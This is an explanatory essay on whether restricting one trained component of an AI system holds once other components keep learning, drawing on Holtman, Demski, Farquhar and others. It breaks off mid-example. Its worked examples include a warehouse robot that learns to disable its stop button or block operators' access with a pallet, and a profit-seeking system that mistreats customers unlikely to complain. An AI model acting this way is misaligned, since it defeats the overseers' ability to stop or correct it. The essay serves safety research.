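# Restricting what one trained component can learn without other components making up for it

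## Restricting one part of a system whose parts learn together

Many AI systems consist of several components that learn at the same time. A component is any part with its own trainable weights or its own role. A robot may have one network that processes camera images and another that drives the motors. A planning program may have a model of the world and a separate part that uses it to choose actions. To keep a particular skill or piece of knowledge out of such a system, a developer sometimes restricts what one component can learn, hold or pass on.

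After a developer restricts one component, the others keep learning. If the missing skill would help the system do better at what it is trained for, training pushes the other components towards supplying it, and the system can regain the skill through them. This is called compensation. The developer wants non-compensation, meaning that training the other components does not restore what the restriction took away.

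### How components learn from a shared error

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training runs the network on an example and measures the difference between its output and the correct answer as a single number, the error. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial, training raises a reward instead of lowering an error.) The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the error would change, and in which direction, if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with the next example.

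Engineers can train components separately, each on its own target. For example, a vision network can learn to predict where objects are, and a controller can then use those predictions. End-to-end training drops the intermediate targets and trains all the components together on the error of the final output. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) compared the two approaches in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, on robot tasks such as hanging up a coat hanger and screwing a cap onto a bottle. Their seven-layer network had about 92,000 weights and mapped camera images directly to motor commands. Trained end to end, it was more consistent and handled new situations better than a version whose vision and control parts had learned separately. They say this is partly because the control layers can adapt to imperfect perception.

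Here compensation is an advantage. It becomes a problem when someone has made the perception imperfect on purpose. The final error is a single number that doesn't show which flaws were deliberate or which component was meant to do which job, so training adjusts any weight in the system that could reduce it.

### Why anyone would want a part kept ignorant

One reason to restrict a single part is to prevent misuse. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dual-use dilemma in which a model that helps with vaccines may also help with biological weapons, because the underlying knowledge overlaps. A developer who could remove only the dangerous part could release the rest widely and keep the full system for trusted users. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions does not achieve this, since the knowledge stays in the weights. *Position: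 Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing a capability, so that it does not show, from removing it, so that nobody can draw it out. The paper classifies most training on demonstrations or human preferences as suppression.

Another reason to restrict one part of a system is to limit what the system knows about the people who oversee it. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, imagines a company that uses a learning system to deal with customers and maximize profit. Mistreated customers may complain to a regulator, who may fine the company. A system with an accurate world model will work out which customers tend to complain, serve them properly, and treat the rest worse, counting the expected fine as a business expense. If the world model leaves out the regulator,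 the system loses both the incentive and the ability to do this. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, applies the same idea to an emergency stop button. The agent plans in a world model that deliberately differs from the real world, then carries out the chosen action in the real world.

*Thoughts on Human Models* argues more broadly for systems that do not model people at all. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and the plan looks good to human reviewers. If the system knows nothing about human judgement, the reviewers' approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, the plan may merely appeal to the reviewers. A psychological model of humans would also make it easier for the system to manipulate them. But the essay concedes that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of people, because even an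 abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it.

In all these cases the forbidden knowledge is useful to the system. The regulator affects profits, and knowing virology helps a language model predict the next word of a virology paper. Restricting this knowledge therefore leaves an error, which the other components learn from. If the knowledge were useless, restricting it would not hurt performance, and the restriction would hold by itself.

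### Five kinds of restriction

The simplest method is to withhold data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on language models whose developers removed text on dual-use biology before training. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. Makers of biological models also filter data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of the genome model Evo 2 contains no genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. This filtering applies to every component of a model. If the text is withheld from only one component, the others may still learn it.

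Freezing keeps chosen weights fixed while the rest train. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested it on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Their systems join a large vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, to a small new network, the "action expert", which produces the motor commands. When the large model was frozen and only the new parts trained, performance was 0%. The large model had never trained on robot data, and the action expert could not make up for that. The freeze was not intended as a safeguard.

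Blocking updates is a milder measure that lets a component keep learning, but not from every source. When Driess and colleagues trained a whole robot system together, the gradient from the untrained action expert damaged the large model. In one trial, a robot told to clear a spoon into a bin ignored the command and grasped a piece of trash. They fixed this with knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's gradient before it reaches the large model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the method among current refinements. *FineART* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, gives the exact rule, which is that the blocking operator passes values forward unchanged but is treated as a constant when the program computes gradients. It therefore changes which weights receive a gradient without changing the forward calculation.

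The action expert can therefore still read what the large model contains. The large model also learns about robot actions, because Driess and colleagues deliberately train it at the same time to predict actions written as discrete tokens. Someone who wanted to prevent the large model from learning about robot actions would have to worry about training signals like this one.

Editing changes a component after it has learned. In Holtman's design for the profit-maximizing system, the learning algorithm builds as accurate a world model as it can, an editing step makes that model incorrect in a specific way, and the planner uses only the edited version. Holtman proposes this design without an experiment and grants that reliably editing deep networks is an open research problem, since such a network spreads even a simple fact over a massive set of numbers. An easier variant leaves the model alone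 and omits fines from the profit figure the system trains on, but Holtman expects that the model may still learn about the regulator through secondary effects. Commenters on Holtman's forum post *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* disagree about whether learning would also tend to cancel the edit itself.

Deletion, or ablation, means switching off or removing a component. Roland and colleagues add small modules to a language model, one for each sensitive field, such as virology or cybersecurity. They use gradient routing, which means choosing which weights each piece of training data may update, to steer knowledge of each field into its module. Switching off the virology module should then leave a model that resembles one trained without virology papers.

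### A worked example and a measure

A system with two weights is enough to show compensation at work. Its task is to output a number z, which varies from case to case with mean 0 and variance 1. Component A reads z exactly. Component B reads a noisy copy: z plus random noise of variance 0.25 that has nothing to do with z. The output is a·A + b·B, and training adjusts a and b to make the average squared error as small as possible. That error works out as

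$$E = (1 - a - b)^2 + 0.25\,b^2$$

The first term is the part of z that the output misses or overcounts, and the second is the noise that enters through B.

Unrestricted training ends at a = 1 and b = 0, with no error. B contributes nothing, although it carries plenty of information about z. Its gradient at that point is zero, because A has left no error for it to reduce. Researchers call this effect absorption.

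If a restriction on A fixes a at 0, b is still 0 at first, so the output is 0 for every z and the error jumps to 1, the whole variance of z. But the gradient for b changes from 0 to −2, which means the error initially falls at a rate of 2 per unit increase in b. If each training step moves b by a tenth of its gradient, b goes to 0.2, then 0.35, then about 0.46, and settles at 0.8. It stops short of 1 because beyond 0.8 the extra noise increases the error more than the extra signal reduces it. The remaining error is 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The system now explains 80% of the variance, although nobody instructed B to replace A. The shared error was the feedback path, the route by which success at the restricted task changes another component's weights.

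A number for this makes different experiments easier to compare. Define the compensation share as

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{capability after the others are trained} - \text{floor}}{\text{unrestricted capability} - \text{floor}}$$

where the floor is the capability of a system that never had the forbidden information. In the example, capability is the fraction of variance explained. A system that had never had any reading of z could do no better than output the average, which explains nothing, so the floor is 0 and the share is (0.8 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.8. A share of 0 means that the restriction held, and 1 means that the others made up for it completely. The measure is this reference's own and not a standard one.

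If the noise in B has variance s instead of 0.25, the same algebra gives a share of 1/(1 + s). With noise of variance 4 the share falls to 0.2, and with no noise it is 1. The restriction on A is equally strict because a is always 0, but the rest of the system has less information about z as s increases.

In language models, the floor is seldom zero. Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio, which is roughly the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would have been enough to do equally well. A small model that had never trained on a set of children's stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because other children's stories teach most of what is needed. A reader who overlooked this floor might take a score of 0.65 after some restriction for a substantial recovery, when the model had recovered nothing.

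The share also counts capability that the restriction never removed. Suppose a leaky restriction fixes a at 0.5. The system then explains 75% of the variance before B has learned anything, and 95% once b has risen to 0.4. The share is 0.95, though most of that was never lost. So one also needs to measure the capability right after the restriction, before any further training.

### Compensation at once and compensation through training

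"Non-compensation" is not an established term, but the literature has several words for parts of the phenomenon. *Leakage* occurs when restricted information ends up in, or passes through, a component that was not meant to carry it. *Relearning* is the recovery of a removed capability through further training, and *relocation* is its reappearance in different weights. *Self-repair* occurs when one part fails and others immediately take over, without any training.

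That last effect occurs in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and found that another layer compensated within the same calculation, without any change to the weights. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and might be expected to teach a network to tolerate missing parts.

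*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the individual heads that make up such layers, in Pythia-1B and other models. The experimenters replaced one head's output with its output on other text and measured the change in the score of the correct next word. If the score fell by less than the head's own direct contribution, other parts had made up some of the difference. This happened for many heads in the later layers, though the repair was imperfect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) disables three heads in the small model GPT-2 Small, then divides each later head's gain in contribution by the total gain. It attributes 39% of the repair to two heads. This fraction measures a head's part in the compensation, not how much of the capability came back, which is what the compensation share measures.

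A model may also make up for missing knowledge while in use. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model could rebuild removed knowledge by combining the harmless facts and reasoning steps it still has. This too can happen without changing the weights, so it needs no feedback path.

Switching a component off does not reveal compensation that happens through training. In the noisy-copy system, ablating A while b is still 0 destroys the capability entirely, so a tester who stopped there would report a perfect restriction. The 80% comes back only after B has trained.

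## The argument over whether the other parts must compensate

In the noisy-copy system, B took over from A because one training program adjusted both weights on the same error. A designer could instead build a system in which the error caused by the restriction never reaches the other components. Some people expect a capable learner to find a way around any such arrangement that reduces its reward. Holtman, who proposed the agent that plans with a deliberately incorrect world model, thinks compensation happens only under particular conditions, which a designer can often remove.

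Suppose a warehouse robot earns 100 units on a day when nobody interrupts it. On one day in ten, the operators press its stop button and it loses 50 of those units. It can also spend 1 unit each morning to disable the button. With an accurate model, the planner scores leaving the button alone at 95 and disabling it at 99, so the robot disables it. If the designers change "one day in ten" to "never" in the model, the scores become 100 and 99, so the robot leaves the button alone and earns 95 on average.

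The edit therefore reduces the robot's earnings by 4 units a day. If anything in training moves the robot's weights towards higher earnings, it also moves them towards disabling the button again.

### The objection and Holtman's reply

Holtman's agent has both an accurate world model and an edited copy of it. The learning algorithm checks the accurate model against a record of past observations, actions and rewards. The planner uses the edited copy to make decisions, and their outcomes go into the record.

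When Holtman announced the paper in a forum post on 21 December 2021, a commenter objected that the learned model would compensate for the distortion if everything sat inside a single reinforcement-learning system, with no separate signal training the world model to predict accurately. In such a system, only reward changes the model's weights, and the agent earns its reward by acting on the edited copy. Training would therefore favour any learned model that led to good decisions after editing, whether or not it was accurate before.

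Holtman replied that, for this failure to occur, the learning algorithm would have to build errors into the first model that the edit would then cancel, giving the planner a correct model. This can happen only if errors made in advance can defeat the edit. They can't defeat an editing program that overwrites the relevant part of the model, or one that keeps adjusting the model until it meets some criterion. (Holtman said that research on fairness in machine learning had begun to use adjustment loops like this.) There must also be a feedback loop that finds the right errors. It would have to work against the learning algorithm, which favors models that fit past observations over models with errors that contradict them.

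Holtman thought that many people on the forum assume reward maximization will always find a way around a restriction. He rejected this as a general rule, especially for agents that do more than maximize reward. But he didn't claim that compensation is impossible. He thought it could be harder to rule out in model-free systems, which learn what to do without building a full model of the world, and he offered no assurance against an attacker who deliberately manipulates the agent's environment. He agreed that feedback loops deserve attention where human survival is at stake, but complained that people underrate how much mathematics and simulation can help to find and suppress them.

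The commenter largely conceded that the learned model has no incentive to compensate if the learning step discards the edit, so that the algorithm never trains on how well the edited model did. For example, one could then find the part of a model that detects a customer's gender and fix it at a middle value to make the agent less sensitive to gender. But the commenter worried that a learned model may spread its knowledge too widely to edit, a concern Holtman's paper also raises. Evidence that an edit worked would have to come from testing the system, and many regulators and businesspeople are wary of such evidence.

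### The same dispute with one or two weights

An example with a single weight is enough to check both sides of the argument. Suppose the world model predicts a quantity z by multiplying a reading of z by a weight w, so the correct value of w is 1. As before, z has mean 0 and variance 1, and capability is the fraction of the variance that the prediction explains. The edit halves w.

If the training program measures the error after the edit, the error is (1 − w/2)². When w starts at 1, the planner receives ½ and the error is 0.25. The gradient is −0.5, so training raises w. With steps of half the gradient, w goes to 1.25, then 1.44, and eventually settles at 2. The edit still halves the weight, but the planner now receives the correct value, 1, so the commenter's original objection is right about this system.

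If the training program measures the error before the edit, as (1 − w)², the error and the gradient are both 0 at w = 1, so the planner keeps receiving ½ however long training lasts. A better learning algorithm would only reach w = 1 sooner. The compensation share is 0.75, but all of that is capability that the halving never removed.

If the edit overwrites w with 0, the planner receives 0 whatever w is. The gradient for w is therefore 0 even if training measures the error after the edit, and setting w wrong in advance can't offset the edit. An edit that repeats until it meets a criterion is also hard to counteract. For example, if the edit halves the weight until it is at most ½, a learned value of 2 becomes 1 and then ½, and no value of w gets more than ½ through to the planner.

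Holtman is right about these edits, but they don't stop a second weight from learning the same thing. Suppose a weight v multiplies the same reading z, lies outside the edit and starts at 0. After the edit sets w to 0, the system predicts (0 + v)·z. If training measures the error of this prediction, the error is (1 − v)², and v climbs to 1. The share is then 1, even though nothing has reversed the edit. So an irreversible edit is not enough when the feedback loop exists and another weight can carry the knowledge.

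The same two weights also illustrate the commenter's worry about knowledge that is spread out. If w and v are trained together before the edit, both starting from 0 with error (1 − w − v)², they always have the same gradient and each ends at ½. Overwriting w leaves v at ½, and the system still explains 75% of the variance. With ten such weights, each ends at one tenth, and overwriting one of them leaves a system that explains 99%. This happens without a feedback loop, because nothing in the training concentrates the knowledge in one weight.

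Holtman describes two ways around this problem. The first is to learn a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, instead of an opaque network. He reports that Kusner and colleagues showed how to edit a learned causal model automatically so that it meets their criterion for gender fairness. The second, from his own work on counterfactual planning, leaves the opaque model unedited and wraps it in a causal graph, and the combination makes the specifically incorrect predictions.

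For the warehouse robot, the designers might fix "button pressed" at "no" in the graph whenever the planner requests a prediction. Then it would matter much less how many weights store information about the button. But the model may also have learned that earnings drop on days when a supervisor walks to the control panel. Fixing the button's value does not remove that association, so the planner might choose actions that keep supervisors away.

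### Why a strong learner might get round the structure

So far the designer has been free to choose where training measures the error. That may not be possible in an efficient system, because its knowledge, goals and planning may not be separate. Holtman notes that many popular reinforcement-learning systems merge or approximate the building blocks in his diagram to save computation or memory. Some learn only a function for choosing the next action. He still counts this function as a predictive world model, since it encodes how actions lead to rewards. But because the model and planner are not separate, there is nowhere between them to insert an editing program, and reward trains the whole function.

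Even a designer who keeps the model separate has to choose what it should model. A robot can't predict everything that happens in a warehouse, and it makes sense to spend limited memory on whatever affects earnings. Earnings then influence how the model trains. To put this in numbers, suppose training minimizes the model's own prediction error plus λ times the error after the edit, where the edit again halves w:

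$$E = (1-w)^2 + \lambda\,(1 - w/2)^2$$

λ is how much reward leaks into the model's training. The minimum is at w = (4 + 2λ)/(4 + λ). If λ is 0, w is 1 and the planner receives 0.5, as the edit intends. If λ is 1, w is 1.2 and the planner receives 0.6. If λ is 4, the planner receives 0.75. Holtman's point about past observations applies because the need to fit them limits how far w can move.

A larger system has spare weights. Add a weight v that the planner uses but that plays no part in the model's own predictions:

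$$E = (1-w)^2 + \lambda\,(1 - w/2 - v)^2$$

Now w = 1 and v = ½ bring both terms to 0 for any λ above 0. The model fits every past observation perfectly, and the planner still receives the correct value. The observations do not constrain v. If reward leaks at all and some spare weight can carry the knowledge, enough training restores the full capability. The more weights a system has, the more likely one of them can do this, so the intuition that Holtman rejected has some merit.

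People can also supply the feedback that training leaves out. Holtman says that his modified agents are worse economic actors if one looks only at their reward. A company that tries twenty versions of an editing program and keeps the most profitable one would therefore be selecting for edits that don't work, even though no gradient passes through the edit. Holtman envisions a regulator who requires the design and can audit it, which would help if the audit covers how the company chose its editing program.

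Still, the claim that a strong enough learner always compensates is too broad. When λ is exactly 0, the learner's strength makes no difference, because no error changes any weight. Holtman also points out that children can play a game in which the floor is lava, and that a business owner can treat male and female customers alike while knowing that one group is more profitable. So a mind can plan with a model that it knows to be wrong. But the children want the game to continue and the owner has the law and a reputation to consider, while only the wiring keeps the edit in place in Holtman's agent.

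### Demski's protected predictor

Abram Demski arrives at a similar architecture in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, starting from the question of how a system can learn to act. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback on how well a strategy did into improvements to its parts. John Holland made an early attempt at it with systems of many small rules, which he began working on in the 1970s. A rule that produced a good output received virtual money and passed a share back to the rules that had activated it. The scheme was open to parasites, rules that accumulated money by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. Demski describes backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, as the correct version of what Holland was attempting.

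Backpropagation still needs an error to start from. A system that learns to predict can always get one by comparing its prediction with what actually happened. Learning to act is harder because the feedback doesn't show which earlier actions earned the reward, or what a different action would have earned. Demski argues that the system therefore has to learn in two stages. It learns to predict, including how much reward lies ahead, and uses those predictions to train its behaviour. If the predicted future reward goes up after an action, the action was probably good. He calls the predictive part "incorruptible" because it learns from observations and the part that acts has no influence over it.

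Holtman's design needs the same separation. If Demski is right, engineers have a reason besides safety to build it, because predictions that drifted towards whatever earned the most reward would be a bad guide to action. This makes it a little less likely that a separate world model is an unnatural structure that training or competition will soon remove.

But Demski himself is dissatisfied with this arrangement. He finds it inelegant for a system to need one learning procedure for predicting and another for acting. He also thinks a predictor should focus on what matters and not waste processing power, but if practical concerns can shape what it learns, they can corrupt it, as the parasites corrupted Holland's economy. In the equations above, a predictor seems to need λ above 0 to be useful, while λ must be 0 for it to be safe.

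His other objection is that the result looks like two agents, one pursuing accuracy and the other pursuing utility. An agent that broke free of this structure would lose what made it able to act well. He adds that the structure could be natural for a system with only partial agency, meaning roughly one that optimizes some things and leaves others alone. Holtman's robot is meant to be such a system, since it should pursue earnings and ignore the button.

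Demski's essay is weak evidence about what real systems will do. He calls it "slightly crazy" and presents its main claims as conjecture. He also discusses methods that seem to work without the protected predictor. Policy-gradient learning credits every earlier action with the reward that follows and relies on the mistakes averaging out, which he says requires returning to similar situations many times. Evolution also shapes behaviour directly, through reproductive success. So an engineer can leave out the predictor and let reward affect all the weights.

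The planner in Holtman's diagram only scores actions and picks the best, so it has no weights to train. Demski's acting part does learn, and whether it can compensate depends on what it learns from. Suppose the robot has a learned policy instead of a planner. If the policy trains on the edited model's predictions, it gets 100 for leaving the button alone and 99 for disabling it, so it learns to leave the button alone. If it trains on actual earnings and tries both actions, it gets 95 for leaving the button alone and 99 for disabling it, so it learns to disable the button. It doesn't need a model of the button to learn this, so even a perfect edit to the model wouldn't prevent it.

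### How strong the pressure is

These arguments can establish whether training pushes towards the missing capability, but not how strongly. In the earlier system with the spare weight v, if w is held at 1 and each training step moves v by a tenth of its gradient, the distance between v and ½ shrinks by a fraction 0.2λ per step. If λ is 1, the distance halves in about three steps. If λ is 0.001, halving it takes about 3,500 steps, and after 100 steps v has covered only 2% of the distance. Both systems would eventually compensate fully. Someone who tested them after 100 steps would conclude that the edit had failed in the first and held in the second, and would be right if training stopped there.

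Neither Holtman nor the commenter nor Demski measured anything like λ in a real network, and a single number might not capture it. The push on a weight depends on how much error the restriction leaves, and it may weaken or change direction as the rest of the network learns. Compensation also depends on how much of the missing knowledge the other components can access. In the noisy-copy system, the compensation share depended on how noisy B's reading was, although the gradient on b just after the restriction was −2 at every noise level.

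## What a restriction would need in order to hold

In the examples above, the spare weight v took over because it received an error and read the same quantity as the restricted weight. So a developer who wants a restriction to hold can try to ensure that no feedback path leads from the restricted capability to the other components, and that those components have no substitute for the missing information. Fully meeting either condition would be nearly enough to stop compensation through training, but this is rarely possible. The restriction must also prevent people from getting the forbidden capability by combining the permitted parts, or from restoring it with a little further training.

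### No feedback path

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, ask when a learning algorithm can correct one part of a system without disturbing the rest. Their example is a burrito stand where one cook heats the tortillas, a second adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only what the second cook does.

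They start from an existing definition of modularity for systems that don't learn. Two functions are independent if knowing one doesn't help anybody write a shorter description of the other. When that holds, an engineer can change one function without the other changing to compensate. In a learning system the functions change at every update, so the independence has to survive each one. Chang and colleagues prove that it does if and only if the functions start out independent and the algorithm satisfies

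$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0$$

δ₁ to δ_T are the gradients for the system's successive decisions, x is the record of what the system just did, and f is its current functions. I is the information the gradients share once x and f are known. The equality holds up to a constant.

No program can calculate I in general, so Chang and colleagues replace it with a test on a diagram of the learning algorithm. The diagram has an arrow from each value to whatever the algorithm calculates from it. If the algorithm calculates a hidden intermediate value and uses it in two gradients, those gradients are dependent. The noisy-copy system fails this test because the gradients for a and b both contain the error of the combined output. Ordinary end-to-end training fails for the same reason.

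Chang and colleagues apply the test to reinforcement-learning algorithms in which a separate function scores each possible action. Policy-gradient methods fail because they divide the scores by their sum to get probabilities, and that sum enters every gradient. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, since several decisions share the total. Single-step temporal-difference methods compare an action's score with the immediate reward plus the best score available in the next situation. They pass if no two decisions in a sequence lead to the same situation and the scoring functions share no weights. Q-learning with a plain table of scores passes, but DQN fails because it uses one neural network for all the actions.

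In one of the paper's experiments, an agent learned a chain of three decisions and then had to change only the last one. A modular algorithm adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also did worse than the modular algorithm, unlearning the two decisions that were already right and then having to relearn them. In another experiment, where the agent returned to an old task, this version did about as well as the modular algorithm, so keeping the weights apart seemed to matter more there than the independence of the gradients. The tasks are tiny, and the experiments measure how fast a system adapts rather than whether a restriction holds.

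A developer can run the test before any training by reading the program. But passing it does not guarantee that other components won't compensate, for two reasons. First, Chang and colleagues point out that the independence holds only within a single update. They expect the functions to depend on each other again over many updates, since the parts of a learner ought to learn to work together. Second, the reward is part of the record x, so an algorithm can pass the test and still train every component on the reward.

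The warehouse robot shows what this allows. Suppose it keeps a table with one score for each of three morning actions. Leaving the stop button alone is still worth 95 and disabling it 99. The robot can also park a pallet across the aisle so that the operators can't reach the button, which takes 2 units off the day's earnings and leaves 98. The designers fix the score for disabling at 0. The score for parking the pallet starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the day's earnings whenever the robot tries it at random. After 34 tries the score exceeds 95, and from then on the robot parks the pallet by choice. The algorithm passes the test throughout. With 95 as the floor, the compensation share is (98 − 95)/(99 − 95) = 0.75.

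### Removing the incentive along a chosen path

To prevent this, the designers have to change what the robot is rewarded for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to write down and manipulation easily causes harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

Farquhar and colleagues begin with a causal diagram of the agent's actions, the state of the world and the reward. The agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward. To remove the incentive to control a delicate variable, they break the chain in the training objective and leave the world unchanged. For each action, they calculate the reward that would have followed if the delicate variable had behaved as it would under some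 default action. The agent therefore gets credit only for effects that don't pass through that variable.

In their smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific objective is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident, then took the open path, and its average reward was 1.43.

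For the warehouse robot, the designers would calculate earnings as if the button still worked, whatever the robot had done to it. Disabling the button then scores 94, because it costs 1 unit and brings no benefit, and leaving it alone scores 95. Holtman's planner makes the same choice by a different method. But parking the pallet in the aisle still scores 98, because it keeps operators away from a working button. The designers have to think of the aisle and mark the operators' access to the button as delicate too, which lowers the score for parking the pallet to 93.

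Anyone can check whether the diagram contains a chain through the delicate variable, but it is much harder to establish that the diagram matches the world, which Farquhar and colleagues list as a limitation. They also note that for effects lasting more than one step, no experiment can identify the path-specific quantity without further assumptions. A designer can calculate this quantity in a simulation or approximate it.

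The method also assumes that the delicate state is stable, so that an agent with no incentive to disturb it is unlikely to do harm by accident. This assumption failed in a simulated recommendation system where a population of networks picked articles for users, and users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, the program replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. When Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that decided which networks got copied, users' preferences drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, though, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues say that one can prove a system unstable by finding an ordinary behaviour that goes wrong, but that proving stability remains an open problem.

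This experiment cut a feedback path that works by copying the best networks, which is selection and involves no gradient. A company selects in the same way when it keeps its most profitable editing program. The ice-cream agent earns 1 where an unrestricted agent earns 10, so this kind of selection would eliminate it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), efforts to limit some capabilities can hinder commercial objectives, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always competitive in practice.

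### No substitute information

In the noisy-copy system, training could not make B replace A when B's reading of z was pure noise. The equivalent in a real system would be to let each component pass on only what the others need for the permitted task. This is a version of least privilege, a rule from computer security that gives each program only the access its job requires. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a learned representation can obey this rule. A representation here is the numbers Z that a network calculates from an input X and gives to someone else.

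They want Z to help predict a task label Y and to reveal nothing more. Some leakage is unavoidable, because whoever learns Y also learns whatever correlates with Y. In their collection of face photographs, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so even a system that passed on nothing except that label would reveal something about gender. Stadler and colleagues therefore count only what Z reveals beyond Y. Their condition, with a parameter γ, is that for every attribute S of the input,

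$$\frac{\Pr[\text{guess } S \text{ correctly from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{guess } S \text{ correctly from } Y]} \le 2^{\gamma}$$

They measure usefulness in the same way, by how many times more often someone guesses Y correctly with Z than without it. Their theorem assumes that every label is possible for every input, as when annotators disagree about whether a face is smiling. Under that assumption, a representation that satisfies the condition can't make correct guesses of Y more than 2^γ times as frequent. If γ is 0, only a constant or random Z satisfies the condition, and such a Z doesn't help anyone guess Y.

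The theorem guarantees that some attribute has a leakage factor at least as large as the factor by which Z improves guesses of the label, but a particular attribute can have a smaller one. For example, suppose half of the photographs show an open mouth, and annotators label 90% of these as smiling, against 10% of the rest. Z encodes exactly whether the mouth is open, so it raises the accuracy of guessing the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. The label alone allows a correct guess about the mouth 90% of the time, and adding Z raises this to 100%, so the leakage factor for this attribute is only 1.11. An attribute with a factor of at least 1.8 can be constructed by giving it ten equally likely values for each label, nine that occur only with the more common mouth position for that label and one that occurs only with the rarer position. The label alone then allows a correct guess of this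 attribute 10% of the time, and the label and Z together allow 20%, a factor of 2.

Nobody would care about that attribute, so although the theorem rules out a representation that is useful and hides everything else, it doesn't establish that any particular forbidden fact gets through. The theorem also doesn't apply when the input fully determines the label, because a component can then pass on the label alone and meet the condition perfectly.

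The experiments suggest that attributes people care about leak as well. Stadler and colleagues trained networks on about 13,000 photographs to predict 12 attributes, one at a time, and gave an adversary a fifth of the photographs to learn from. For every task, the representation helped the adversary guess at least one other attribute more than it helped with the task. For example, a network trained to recognize smiling helped the adversary guess whether the person was white. They then trained the networks to hide whichever attribute leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but another one always leaked in its place.

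A developer who wants to hide one fact may be able to, since hiding one attribute often worked. But a forbidden skill such as designing a pathogen is not a yes-or-no attribute, and a developer would have to list the many facts that could stand in for it. A leak also does not always lead to compensation. Stadler and colleagues trained their adversary specifically to find the attribute, whereas joint training pushes another component to use the attribute only when that would reduce the shared error.

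The alternative is to keep the information out of every component by filtering the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this requires finding nearly every document that gives rise to the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes this as difficult for datasets as large as those leading developers use. It also says filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. That makes sense if a complex skill takes many documents to learn and the few that a filter misses aren't enough to teach it.

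Before deployment, a developer can train a small classifier to detect a particular fact in what one component passes to another. If the classifier detects the fact, the requirement has failed. If it doesn't, a better classifier or more data might still detect it, and the test covers only the facts someone thought to test for.

### No assembly from permitted parts

Such a check can also miss a capability that no component has but the whole system does. Spera (2026) formalizes this problem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A system has a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which yields a new capability once the system has every capability the rule requires. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the set's *closure*, which is everything the system can reach. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera proves that two sets can each be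 safe while their union is not.

The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, which yields f from u₁ and u₂ together. Only f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can reach nothing else, but two agents with one each can together reach f. For instance, one agent might know a customer's password while the other holds the device that receives the customer's login codes. Spera also shows that the problem can't arise when every rule needs only one capability, because then one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could.

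The proof takes a few lines, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known the underlying phenomenon. The result matters for audits because approving each component separately gives a developer no guarantee about the whole system, and better checks on individual components won't provide one.

It is less certain how often real systems contain such rules. Spera examined 900 records of software agents using several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. An automated procedure identified many of these steps, one team processed both benchmarks, and checks on two more benchmarks were still pending. The records describe tools such as flight search, so they give no direct evidence about components inside a neural network. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and the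 three-capability example contradicts its second theorem, under which each added capability enlarges the closure by less when the system already has more. Adding u₂ to an empty system enlarges the closure by one, but adding it to a system that has u₁ enlarges it by two. The main theorem doesn't depend on the second.

A trained network differs from Spera's model in at least two relevant ways. The model treats capabilities as all or nothing, and its rules are there from the start, whereas a network has to learn how to combine what its parts hold. A variation on the earlier systems shows the effect of both differences. Let component A read x₁ and component B read x₂, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently. The forbidden quantity is the product z = x₁·x₂. Given only x₁, the best guess for z is 0, which explains none of the variance, and the same is true of x₂. Every test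 of a single component for substitute information would therefore find none.

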